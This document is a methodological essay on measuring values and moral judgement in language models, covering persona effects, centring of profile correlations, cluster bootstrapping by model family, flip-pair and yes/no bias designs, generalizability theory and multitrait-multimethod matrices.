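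| Foundation | Inertia index | Change from answers without a persona | Share of answers on the top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .499 | .288 | 90.6% |
| Care | .460 | .285 | 88.5% |
| Loyalty | .201 | .470 | 68.1% |
| Authority | .186 | .476 | 66.0% |
| Purity | .166 | .432 | 61.9% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models have a default orientation, especially towards care and fairness, that personas do little to change. Part of their evidence is that results from three separately generated sets of personas correlated at about .99. This is weaker evidence than it looks because all three sets came from the same lists, and three random samples of 200 people from one country would also give nearly identical averages. The comparison with answers given without a persona is more direct evidence, since the order of the values stayed much the same, with rank correlations of .90 to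 .98.

The uneven effect of personas can mislead researchers who use them as respondents. Suppose two tests both measure care well, but nearly every persona gives one of the same two answers. The little variation that remains may be mostly noise, in which case the tests will correlate weakly across personas. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that the tests measure different things.

Tradition has the opposite problem, because its scores vary widely with the persona's religion. In the three models Lee and colleagues could check, non-religious personas averaged 2.48 on tradition and Orthodox Christian ones 4.32. Religion's effect on tradition was 1.42 standard deviations, against 0.32 for universalism. Two tests of tradition could therefore correlate strongly just because both depend on the word "Orthodox" in the prompt. That correlation would be good evidence that the model portrays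 religious people consistently, perhaps by repeating a stereotype, as Lee and colleagues caution, but it would not show how much weight the model gives tradition without an assigned persona.

### Profile correlations and correlations across models

Researchers can compare respondents on one value, asking whether Jack values tradition more than Jane does, or compare values within one respondent, asking whether Jack values tradition more than benevolence. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) measured how stable both kinds of ranking are when the conversation topic changes. For Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the ranking of fictional characters on a value correlated at .43 between topics, while the ranking of values within the model's own profile, with no character to play, correlated at .84. The gap has more than one possible cause because the set-ups differ, but researchers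 can't use either correlation as a substitute for the other.

A common mistake is to report a correlation between profiles as evidence that a test can tell models apart. In this invented example, three models take a questionnaire and a scenario test, each of which measures four values:

| Model | Questionnaire | Scenario test | Correlation between the two profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.1, 4, 2, 1 | 4.9, 4, 2, 1 | .999 |
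| B | 5.0, 4, 2, 1 | 5.0, 4, 2, 1 | 1.000 |
| C | 4.9, 4, 2, 1 | 5.1, 4, 2, 1 | .999 |

On the first value, A scores highest on the questionnaire and lowest on the scenario test, and C does the reverse. The correlation across the three models on that value is −1, although the last column seems to show excellent agreement. A's questionnaire profile also matches C's scenario profile better than it matches A's own.

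The high correlations come from the pattern 5, 4, 2, 1, which all three models share. Centring removes this pattern by subtracting from each score the average of all the models on that value in that test. For the first value, the average is 5 in both tests, so A's scores become +0.1 and −0.1, C's become −0.1 and +0.1, and every other score becomes 0. A's two profiles are then (+0.1, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0, 0), which correlate at −1.

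Subtracting each model's own average would not reveal the reversal. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* so that a model that rates everything highly doesn't appear to hold every value strongly. The correction is sensible for that purpose, but it leaves the shared pattern in place, so A's correlation would still be .999.

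Personality researchers have found the same problem in people. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* reports that uncentred emotion profiles correlated highly for every pair, because most people rate positive emotions above negative ones. Models' profiles can be even more similar. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), they correlated at .99 or above for every pair among the ten models.

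Centring can also strengthen the evidence that models differ. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) had eight models judge up to 105 short moral stories in six languages. A model's judgements in one language correlated at .88 on average with its judgements in another, but the correlation between different models in the same language also reached .81, since they all condemned the obvious wrongs. The researchers then centred the judgements by subtracting the average judgement of each story in each language, along with each model's own average. A model's correlation with itself across languages fell to .56, but for 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language, the closest match was the same model in another language, compared with 25 before centring and about 5 expected by chance.

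An uncentred profile correlation is still the right statistic for some claims about the pattern models share, such as the claim that models in general put benevolence above power.

### Small samples and model families

Suppose 25 models take two tests of care, and the scores correlate at .25. Fisher's transformation converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal. The converted value is 0.255, with a standard error of 1/√(25 − 3), or 0.213. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a 95 per cent interval from about −.16 to .59, so the tests could be unrelated or agree fairly well. At the same correlation, it would take about 62 models for the interval to exclude zero. More items or repeats would measure each model more precisely, but the sample size would still be 25.

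That calculation assumes that the models are independent, which they rarely are. Kirgis tested 21 models from six companies and found that their moral ratings clustered by company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more of the same mistakes when they share a developer or a base architecture. In the extreme case, if 25 models from five companies were five sets of exact copies, there would be only five observations, and the interval would run from about −.81 to .93.

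Differences between model families can also make scores on two tests correlate. If one company's models score high on both tests and another's score low on both, this difference between two companies will produce a correlation across all the models, even if the tests rank the models within each company differently.

Resampling by family, or the cluster bootstrap, accounts for this. The researcher draws families at random with replacement until there are as many draws as there were families. Each draw adds all of that family's models to the sample, so a family drawn twice is included twice. The researcher computes the correlation, repeats the procedure several thousand times, and uses the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, used the same method for groups of related comparisons. Keeping the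 groups together made the intervals 11 to 27 per cent wider than treating each comparison as independent.

Companies don't always disclose which models descend from which, but *PhyloLM* (2024) can reconstruct much of the family tree from the models' outputs alone. With only five or six families, the bootstrap tends to understate uncertainty, so it helps to leave out each family in turn and see whether the result depends on one of them. Even separate families are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models share more of their mistakes.

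### What a single model can show

Lin ranks the uses of a model by how much evidence they need. Labelling texts mainly requires accurate and consistent labels, whereas describing the model itself in psychological terms requires construct validity. Claiming that the model simulates people also requires comparing it with those people, and claiming that it explains how people think requires evidence about its internal processes.

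Lin advises keeping the respondent the same throughout a study. An unannounced update can replace the model between two rounds of testing, and running two conditions at different temperatures can create a difference unrelated to the question. Lin also recommends varying content and presentation separately, and criticises a study that used Chinese prompts for simulated Chinese participants and English ones for simulated Americans, because the language could have caused any difference between the two groups. Testing both identities in both languages would separate the effect of language from that of identity.

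A study of one model can support useful claims if it samples enough contexts. The housing charity from the earlier example has already chosen its model, so it doesn't need a correlation across models. It can collect 200 varied letters from tenants and estimate how often the model's replies are honest, treating each letter as one observation. It could also write 60 system prompts, measure honesty under each with both the dilemmas and the letters, and correlate the two scores across prompts. A strong correlation would justify using the quicker dilemma test to choose among similar prompts for this model, but not to choose between this model and a competitor's, because differences in training could affect the two scores in ways that a change of prompt does not.

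## Separating a model's judgement from the form of the question

The charity's dilemma test asks each question in only one form, and that form may affect the score. Early studies of moral surveys mostly showed that such effects exist. More recent work tries to identify which feature of the question causes them and to estimate the judgement separately.

### Early evidence

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, about half of which had an obvious answer. They put each scenario in six forms: three wordings of the question, each with the two possible actions in either order. They averaged over the forms to get a model's overall choice, but two models can both average .50 when one picks an action with probability .50 in every form and the other picks it with probability .95 in three forms and .05 in the other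 three. Scherrer and colleagues therefore computed a consistency index, which is 1 when all forms give the same probabilities. The first model would score 1 and the second about .29. Three small OpenAI models were confident in each form but inconsistent between forms, even when the right answer was obvious.

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) tested ten models on a popular online quiz that asks people to agree or disagree with 62 political propositions. Five of the models picked an option at most once unless the prompt pressed them to choose. When pressed, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 propositions if the question was reworded, such as by asking for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". When it had to write a blog post or similar text instead of picking an option, it went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 propositions, and never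 from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing. This one-way shift suggests that at least one of the formats biases answers in a consistent direction.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for a number instead of the option's text, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation of human answers between countries. Khan and colleagues also re-examined a report that GPT-4o values human lives differently by nationality. The model ranked 11 countries when it had to choose, but it chose "no preference" every time that option was available. Neither format is clearly more accurate, because forcing a choice can produce a preference the model doesn't otherwise have, and a neutral option lets it give a safe answer that it learned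 in training.

### The flip pair

The basic tool for measuring a form effect is the flip pair, two questions that pose the same decision and differ in one feature. Suppose a researcher asks a model whether it approves of an act and, in a separate conversation, whether it opposes the act. The model endorses the act if it answers "yes" to the first question or "no" to the second. It answers "yes" to the first with probability .90 and "no" to the second with probability .30.

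On a scale from −1 (always rejects the act) to +1 (always endorses it), these probabilities become 2 × .90 − 1 = .80 and 2 × .30 − 1 = −.40. Their average, .20, is the model's stance, and half the difference between them, .60, is the form effect. There is a quicker way to get the same results:

- stance = .90 + .30 − 1 = .20
- form effect = .90 − .30 = .60

The model leans slightly in favour of the act, but it tends to say "yes" both when asked whether it approves and when asked whether it is opposed. A researcher who asked only the first question would report strong support, while one who asked only the second would report that the model leans against the act. A model that says "yes" to one question as often as it says "no" to the other has a form effect of zero, whatever its stance.

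### Word, position, label and verdict

A form effect of .60 could have several causes. If the question ends with "Answer yes or no", a model may favour "yes" because of the word itself or because it is the option printed first. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Haonan Huang, 2026) separates such causes with crossed designs, which vary each feature independently of the others.

Suppose the form effect is .60 when "yes" comes first and .20 when "no" comes first. A pull towards the word "yes" contributes equally to both figures, while a pull towards the first option raises the first figure and lowers the second by the same amount. The pull towards "yes" is therefore (.60 + .20) / 2 = .40, and the pull towards the first option is (.60 − .20) / 2 = .20.

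The word pull still mixes a preference for the word "yes" with a preference for affirming, because "yes" is also an affirmative verdict. To separate the two, Huang has models reply with a letter, and the prompt defines A as yes and B as no, or the reverse. Crossing this with the order of the options and with "approve" or "oppose" gives eight versions of each question. Huang uses the term verdict attachment for when a model keeps affirming whatever the question proposes, no matter which letter means yes or where it appears. The eight versions also yield the model's stance, its pull towards a particular letter and its pull towards a position in the list of options.

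Huang ran these tests on 20 moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted dying and redistribution. Each dilemma sets the option with the best balance of costs and benefits against one that follows a moral rule. The tests covered ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, most of them at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million questions. Some models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover only the other 18.

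| Configuration | Apparent form effect, yes/no questions | Verdict attachment, A/B labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −.91 | +.04 |
| Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | −.74 | +.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −.08 | +.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | +.01 | +.22 |
| Sonnet 5, low reasoning | +.12 | +.32 |

In an ordinary flip pair with "yes" printed first, Sonnet 4.5's apparent effect was −.91, which is possible only if it answered "no" at least 91 per cent of the time on average, both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. Of this effect, −.70 came from the word and −.21 from the position. With letters as labels, Sonnet 4.5 had no clear tendency to affirm or reject, so it seems to have favoured the word "no" and the option printed last rather than rejection itself. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Huang's scoring program could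 read complete sets of answers for only 736 of the 1,728 planned comparisons.

GPT-5.6-Luna has almost no apparent effect and would pass a standard audit with reversed questions. But when the labels were letters, it had the largest verdict attachment of any configuration. Huang repeated the test with four other pairs of labels, including numerals and symbols, and at three levels of reasoning. All 15 results were positive, from +.16 to +.42. Huang concludes that the yes/no format hides the attachment. The attachment may instead arise mostly when a model has to translate its answer into a label.

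In a further test in the supplement, Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite course of action, instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". GPT-5.6-Luna's verdict attachment then fell to between +.07 and +.13, depending on the labels, and none of these values differed clearly from zero. The yes/no questions now showed a pull towards "no" of −.29, where there had been almost none. In Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, the same rewriting made the apparent effect slightly larger. This means that GPT-5.6-Luna's +.42 depends on how the question is reversed and is not a fixed property of the model.

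### Mixed effects of reasoning

Letting a model reason before it answers sometimes reduces such effects. With reasoning on, the apparent effect moved .70 closer to zero in Sonnet 4.5 and .31 closer in Haiku 4.5. In Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting reduced the position pull from −.13 to −.02 but did not clearly change the word pull. In GPT-5.4-mini, the apparent effect rose from +.01 without reasoning to +.19 at low effort and +.11 at high effort.

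The total can mislead. For GPT-5.6-Luna, the apparent effect stayed between −.07 and −.09 at all three reasoning settings, while verdict attachment fell from +.42 to +.32 and then +.22. A researcher who looked only at the flip pair would wrongly conclude that reasoning made no difference.

The setting is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 5 did no measurable reasoning on 99.1 per cent of questions. Sonnet 4.6 had a budget of 8,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) and typically used seven. Studies that compare reasoning with no reasoning should therefore report how much reasoning the models did.

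### Robust, or merely decided?

A small form effect does not prove that a model resists changes of form. If the model already endorses an act nearly every time, a push towards "yes" can hardly raise the figure, and a push towards "no" may be too weak to lower it much. This is called saturation. Huang describes it with two quantities. Susceptibility, *m*, is how far a form shifts the model's stance, and *s* is how wide a range of stances leaves the answer uncertain, so a small *s* means a decisive model. If θ is the stance measured on a separate graded scale, the two probabilities in a flip pair are

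p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s)),

with +m for the form that favours the act and −m for the other. Suppose *m* and *s* are both .2:

| Stance θ | Endorsement, favourable form | Endorsement, unfavourable form | Form effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .73 | .27 | .46 |
| .4 | .95 | .73 | .22 |
| .8 | .99 | .95 | .04 |

The model is equally susceptible in every row, but it would appear nearly immune on a test of easy cases. This matters for benchmarks such as ETHICS, which are deliberately limited to clear-cut cases.

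Three configurations had small overall effects, but these are not equally good evidence of robustness. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had 17 of the 18 dilemmas near its point of indifference, where a pull would show, and its estimated susceptibility to the word was only −.03. This is good evidence of robustness to the word, though the interval from −.12 to +.09 is compatible with a modest effect. The model still had a verdict attachment of +.22. Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near that point, and the fitted curves suggest that its small overall effect hid larger pulls towards "no" and towards the first option. Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting was so decisive that the data cannot show how susceptible it is.

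Huang also tested whether the two quantities predict new results. Using the fit for Haiku 4.5 on the original dilemmas, Huang predicted its average word and position effects on ten new ones before looking at the answers. The predicted word effect was −.44 and the observed effect was −.49. For position, the prediction was −.37 and the result was −.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the results, at .20 for the word effect and .39 for position. For position, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have been more accurate than using the formula. The distinction between robustness and saturation holds regardless of these results, but the formula needs more testing.

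### Measuring the judgement without yes or no

Huang measured stance in two ways that avoid yes/no answers. One was a graded scale on which models rated how acceptable each of the two courses of action was, in 24 versions that varied the wording, the range of the scale and which end meant "acceptable". Huang converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1, then subtracted the rating for the rule-following course from the rating for the cost-benefit course. A model that rates the cost-benefit course .7 and the rule-following course .4 therefore has a stance of .3. Stance typically differed by .10 to .21 between equivalent versions, on a scale from −1 to +1, which is much less than the largest effects in the yes/no questions.

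For the free-text measure, models wrote what they would do, and two other language models recorded which course each response chose. Both found a clear choice in 97.5 per cent of 23,035 responses, and they never recorded opposite choices for the same response. Huang correlated the free-text stances with the graded ones across the dilemmas within each configuration, and the median correlation was .87. Stances from the flip pairs agreed with the free text as well as the graded stances did.

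This is convergent evidence that the graded scale puts dilemmas in roughly the right order for a given model. It is much weaker evidence that the scale can distinguish between models, because the configurations share a pattern, as models A, B and C did in the earlier example. The median pairwise correlation between configurations' graded stances is about .84, and Huang did not centre the scores before comparing them with the free text.

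The use of only 18 dilemmas also limits the findings. Asking 1.35 million questions makes the estimates for these dilemmas precise, but does not show whether the results hold for others. Huang's confidence intervals account for this by resampling dilemmas, though in a simulation in the supplement, the nominal 95 per cent intervals captured the true value only about 90 per cent of the time. Most of the dilemmas come from published studies, so they may have been in the models' training data. Because the stories never change, the results show only how the form of the question affects a model's answers, not how it would respond to new moral content.

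### How many forms are enough?

Few researchers can run a million questions, so they need to know how many forms a trustworthy score requires. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1963, answers this by dividing the variance of scores among its sources. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose several models take the same test in several forms, with these results:

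| Source of variance | Amount | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Models | .04 | Some models score higher than others on average over all forms |
| Model by form | .08 | A change of form raises some models' scores relative to others' |
| Residual | .04 | Chance differences between repetitions, and anything else unexplained |

This section omits question forms that raise every model's score equally, because they do not change the models' ranking. They would matter in a comparison with a fixed standard, such as the average human score.

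The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from lasting differences between models. With one form it is .04 / (.04 + .08 + .04) = .25, so the other three quarters of the variance would come from the choice of form and from chance. Averaging over twelve forms divides both of those sources by twelve, which raises the coefficient to .04 / (.04 + .12/12) = .80. Averaging over 27 forms would raise it to .90.

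Repeating a single form raises the coefficient far less, because it reduces only the residual variance. Even 100 repetitions would raise it only to .04 / (.04 + .08 + .0004), or .33. A study that asks each question 100 times in one wording can therefore produce very stable averages and still rank the models badly.

These amounts are invented, but form does seem to matter more than chance. On Huang's graded scale, in the median configuration, about 90 per cent of the variance between equivalent versions came from the version and 10 per cent from repetition. *SaGE* (2024), a study of moral consistency across similar wordings, likewise found that changing how models sample their answers did not make the models more consistent. Huang's coefficients for a single version were high, ranging from .79 to .97, but they measure how well one version preserves the order of dilemmas for one model, not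 how well it preserves the order of models.

The calculation also assumes that the forms are a fair sample of all the forms the researcher cares about. Scherrer and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often users phrase a moral question in each way, so the analyst must choose the forms and their weights, and different choices can lead to different conclusions.

### Biases that averaging cannot remove

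Suppose all twelve forms ask, in slightly different words, whether the model approves of something. Some models say "yes" more readily than others whatever the question. This tendency raises their scores on every form, so the analysis counts it as a lasting difference between models. Of the .04 that the table attributes to such differences, .03 might come from this tendency and only .01 from moral stance. The coefficient would still be .80, and the models' order would be stable but wrong as a ranking of moral stance. Adding more forms of the same kind would bring the coefficient closer to 1 without making the score a better measure of stance.

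Such a bias cancels only if the question forms shift answers in opposite directions, as the two questions in a flip pair do. Even then, a flip pair cannot recover information that the bias has destroyed. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of the stance and form effect from a flip pair add up to at most 1. Sonnet 4.5's apparent form effect in those questions was −.91, so its stances could average at most .09 in size, although they ranged from −.95 to +.67 on the graded scale. When a form effect is that large, it is better to use a different method.

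Answers that stay the same across every change of form can still fail to measure moral judgement, because the model may also give the same answers when the meaning changes. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded 30 moral scenarios so that a few letters or words made a large moral difference. In one, a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", and in the altered version "to shave him". They had 374 Americans and four models rate the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and each person saw only one version of the scenarios.

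People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 for the original version to +0.48 for the altered one, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. Over all 30 scenarios, ratings shifted by an average of 2.20 points for people and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. The two sets of ratings correlated at .99 for the original scenarios and .53 for the altered ones. The instructions had warned that strange words were not errors, so there was no good reason to treat "shave" as a misprint.

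GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the original and altered scenarios correlated at .99. Because the alterations changed the scenarios' meaning, this shows that the model's ratings did not reflect most of the differences. The same correlation would have been excellent evidence of stability if the alterations had been paraphrases. Llama-3.1 did somewhat better, with a correlation of .80, compared with .54 for people. None of the four models is recent, and newer ones may be more sensitive to such changes. The test that Haas and colleagues propose, which includes both relevant and irrelevant changes, could test this.

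## Building and reading a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Rewording a question can show that a model's care ratings are stable, but not that they measure care. To test whether they do, a researcher also needs scores for other traits, to see whether the ratings distinguish care from those traits, and scores from other methods, to see whether the result holds when the format changes.

Campbell and Fiske use a 1957 study to show why a matrix needs more than one trait and more than one method. Researchers interviewed 57 people and scored their attitudes towards their fathers, bosses and peers. Attitudes towards father and boss correlated at .64, but this is weak evidence of a general attitude to authority because attitudes towards father and peers, who have no authority, correlated at .65. The researchers also measured the same attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. Checklist and interview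 scores for attitude towards the boss correlated at −.10, so the high correlations probably came largely from the interview itself.

### A matrix for care, authority and purity

Suppose a researcher wants to compare models on three values and measures each in three ways, which gives nine scores per model. These items are invented:

| | Rating scale | Forced choice | Free-text advice |
|---|---|---|---|
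| Care | How wrong is it to mock a nervous speaker? | Which matters more here, a colleague's distress or the deadline? | A user with an exam on Friday asks how much time to give a flatmate who cries every night |
| Authority | Should a player obey a coach she disagrees with? | Which matters more here, the manager's instruction or the cost? | A user asks whether to follow a head teacher's order that seems pointless |
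| Purity | Can an act be degrading if it hurts nobody? | Which matters more here, keeping a shrine undisturbed or a shorter road? | A user's brother wants to scatter their mother's ashes at a theme park, and the user asks whether to object |

Each score averages many items in several wordings, some of them reversed. Each story appears under only one method, since two methods could agree just because they share a story. Raters score how much weight the advice gives to the value, without knowing which model wrote the advice.

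The forced choices set each value against something outside the matrix, such as cost. If the three values competed only with each other, choosing care would always mean rejecting authority or purity, and every model's three scores would add up to the same total. The variance of that total would be zero, so if the three scores varied equally, their correlations would have to average −.5, whatever the models' values were.

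Nine scores have 36 correlations with one another. The matrix also includes the reliability of each score, so it has 45 cells of four kinds:

| Kind of cell | Campbell and Fiske's name | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same trait, same method | Reliability diagonal | 9 | Care ratings and care ratings from an equivalent set of questions |
| Same trait, different methods | Validity diagonal | 9 | Care ratings and care in the advice |
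| Different traits, same method | Heterotrait-monomethod | 9 | Care ratings and purity ratings |
| Different traits, different methods | Heterotrait-heteromethod | 18 | Care ratings and purity in the advice |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. They should correlate more strongly than scores that share neither trait nor method.
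3. They should also correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method.
4. The traits should relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method. If care is closer to purity than to authority in the ratings, it should be closer to purity in the advice too.

Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and meeting the others is evidence of discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske thought the second criterion almost too obvious to mention, but found that published tests often failed it. They expected most tests to fail the third. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, for example, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but their honesty ratings correlated at only .12 with honesty scores from a word-association test.

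The fourth criterion compares methods with each other rather than models with people. The distinction matters because *MOSAIC* (2026) reports that correlations between moral tests in language models are systematically inconsistent with those in people. A researcher therefore has to estimate how strongly care and purity are related from models, instead of taking the figure from human studies.

### Two tests with the same reliability

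A simple formula shows why reliability cannot replace the matrix:

score = *a* × trait + *b* × method + error

The method term is whatever a model brings to every question in one format, such as a habit of giving high ratings. Suppose the trait, the method and the score each have a variance of 1. The traits correlate with each other at .3, and the methods do not correlate with each other or with the traits. The four kinds of cell then follow from *a* and *b*:

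| Kind of cell | Formula | *a* = .5, *b* = .7 | *a* = .8, *b* = .3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | *a*² + *b*² | .74 | .73 |
| Same trait, different methods | *a*² | .25 | .64 |
| Different traits, same method | .3*a*² + *b*² | .565 | .282 |
| Different traits, different methods | .3*a*² | .075 | .192 |

With *a* = .5 and *b* = .7, the part of the matrix for ratings and advice looks like this, with reliabilities in brackets and same-trait correlations in bold:

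| | Care, rating | Authority, rating | Purity, rating | Care, advice | Authority, advice | Purity, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, rating | (.74) | | | | | |
| Authority, rating | .565 | (.74) | | | | |
| Purity, rating | .565 | .565 | (.74) | | | |
| Care, advice | **.25** | .075 | .075 | (.74) | | |
| Authority, advice | .075 | **.25** | .075 | .565 | (.74) | |
| Purity, advice | .075 | .075 | **.25** | .565 | .565 | (.74) |

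A model's care rating predicts its purity rating much better than it predicts how much care its advice shows. About two thirds of the reliable variance comes from the method, so a ranking of models on "care" would mostly rank them by how they use a rating scale. The test still meets the second criterion, because the correlation between different methods is higher when they measure the same value (.25) than when they measure different values (.075). A researcher who skipped the third criterion could therefore approve the test.

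With *a* = .8 and *b* = .3, the test meets every criterion. Its same-trait correlations of .64 are well above both .282 and .192. But its reliability is slightly lower than the bad test's, so reliability alone gives no reason to prefer the good test.

Campbell and Fiske also use the matrix to estimate method variance, by comparing the correlation between two traits measured by one method with the correlation between the same traits measured by different methods. In the bad test the difference is .565 − .075 = .49, which equals *b*². In the good test it is .282 − .192 = .09.

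### When one model produces every answer

Both cases assume that the methods are unrelated. That is plausible when one score comes from a child's classmates and another from a word test, but here the ratings, choices and advice all come from the same language model. If developers have trained it to sound caring, it may do so in all three formats.

Suppose the method effects in the bad test correlate at .5 instead of zero. The correlation between care ratings and care in the advice rises from .25 to .25 + .5 × .49 = .495, which looks like good agreement. But the correlation between care ratings and purity in the advice rises by the same amount, from .075 to .32. The difference between them is still .175, which shows how little of the agreement is specific to care. For this reason, Campbell and Fiske recommend judging same-trait correlations relative to the other cells rather than by their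 absolute size.

Some methods are more alike than others. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) compared models' answers across paraphrases, related questions, translations, and multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. Paraphrases are so similar that agreement between them is evidence of reliability. Multiple-choice and open-ended questions differ more, since a model picks an option in one and writes its own answer in the other, but both can still make it obvious that someone is asking about the model's values.

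Advice differs more from the other methods if the user asks for help with a problem and never mentions values. The researcher should run each method in a separate conversation so that the model cannot match its earlier answers. It is safer to have humans score the advice, since a language model may share biases with the models it scores.

A trait that should be unrelated to the others can help expose method variance. *Value Entanglement* (2026), which studies how some models conflate different kinds of good, had models rate the morality of actions and the grammaticality of sentences on the same scale from −10 to 10. A researcher could add grammaticality to the matrix as a fourth trait. If models that give high care ratings also give high grammar ratings, the likely causes are that they tend to give high ratings in general or that they actually conflate moral and grammatical quality. Either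 would be a reason to doubt that the care ratings measure only care.

What counts as a method also depends on the claim being tested. A tendency to agree with everything distorts scores on a test of care, but it is the trait of interest in a study of how readily models agree with users.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Random error weakens correlations, an effect called attenuation. Two tests of care may therefore correlate poorly because one is noisy and not because they measure different things. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

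corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of honesty had a reliability of .80, while the word-association test of honesty had a reliability of only .38. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between them from .12 to .12 / √(.80 × .38), or about .22, so noise in the word test explains only a little of the disagreement. The same correction raises the correlation between ratings of courtesy and honesty from .74 to about .91, so the classmates hardly distinguished the two traits.

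The correction does not remove method variance, because a habit that affects every rating in the same way counts as reliable variance. In the bad test from the formula, the same-trait correlation rises only from .25 to .25 / .74 = .34, although both methods measure exactly the same trait. In the good test, the correlation rises from .64 to .88.

With language models, the corrected correlation can depend heavily on which reliability is used. In the earlier example with 100 repetitions of one question form, the averages have a reliability of nearly 1 for measuring how models answer that form, but only .33 for measuring how they answer such questions in general. If two such tests correlate at .20, correcting with the first reliability leaves the correlation at .20, but the second raises it to about .60.

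The corrected correlation of .60 estimates how strongly the tests would correlate if each covered all relevant forms, which is useful for deciding whether they are worth improving. But someone choosing a model today has only the actual scores, which correlate at .20. The corrected value will also be too high if the reliability estimates are too low. For example, an observed correlation of .64 and two reliabilities of .50 would give a corrected correlation of 1.28, which is impossible.

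### Factor models

Campbell and Fiske's criteria involve comparing cells by eye. Confirmatory factor analysis instead estimates how much traits and methods each contribute to the scores. The researcher specifies which unobserved factors affect which scores, and software finds the weights that best reproduce the matrix.

The model closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea has correlated traits and correlated methods. Each of the nine scores depends on one trait factor, one method factor and an error term. The model has 33 unknowns: 18 weights, nine error variances, three correlations between traits and three between methods. The nine scores have 45 variances and covariances, which seems more than enough to estimate them.

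It may not be. These two explanations produce exactly the same matrix as the bad test in the worked example:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from the trait | 25% | 17.5% |
| Share of variance from the method | 49% | 56.5% |
| Correlation between traits | .30 | 0 |
| Correlation between methods | 0 | .13 |

When different sets of values fit equally well, the model is not identified, and collecting more data would not show which set is right. This happens here because every score has the same weights. Real weights differ, so the software can usually find a single solution in principle, but that solution becomes unstable when the weights are similar. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, explain that the model often fails to reach a solution or produces impossible values, such as negative variances.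 This happens even with artificial data generated to fit the model.

The correlated-uniqueness model replaces method factors with correlations, within each method, between the parts of the scores that the traits leave unexplained. This makes the model easier to estimate, but it assumes that the effects of different methods are uncorrelated. If the method effects in the bad test correlated at .5, the model would fit the matrix perfectly and attribute 49.5 per cent of the variance to the traits, nearly twice the true 25 per cent. It would also estimate the correlation between traits as .65 instead of .3. This is a serious weakness in studies of language models, where the effects of different methods probably are correlated.

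Another option is to use one method as the reference and give only the others a method factor. If free-text advice is the reference, "care" means care as it appears in advice, and the method factors describe how ratings and forced choices depart from it. This suits a researcher who mainly wants to know about advice. Using ratings as the reference instead would change what "care" means and could change the results.

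According to Marsh and colleagues, even experts do not agree on which of these models is best. They propose applying Campbell and Fiske's criteria to correlations corrected for measurement error by a simpler factor model, which uses several items for each combination of trait and method. The researcher then averages the correlations in each kind of cell and tests whether the averages differ. They illustrate this with data from 18,047 students on five traits, including interest and enjoyment, in five school subjects.

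Few value tests have close to that many respondents. With 25 language models, the factor model with correlated traits and methods would have more unknowns than respondents. Even single correlations would be imprecise. If 25 independent language models took the good test, the 95 per cent interval around a same-trait correlation of .64 would run from about .33 to .83, and the interval around .282 from about −.13 to .61. With intervals this wide, some cells could easily fail the third criterion by chance.

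Averaging the nine cells of each kind reduces this problem, though not as much as nine separate samples would. A researcher with a few dozen models can compute the difference between the two averages and resample by model family to get an interval for it. If that interval includes zero, the data don't show whether the test meets the criterion.

### Applications to personality and moral tests

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* adapts the matrix to 56 benchmarks, but applications to personality and values are rarer and usually less complete. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the first prominent attempt in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*. They gave 18 models two questionnaires, with 300 and 44 items, on five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each model answered under 1,250 profiles, which combined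 50 short self-descriptions with five ways of introducing the items and five sets of answer options.

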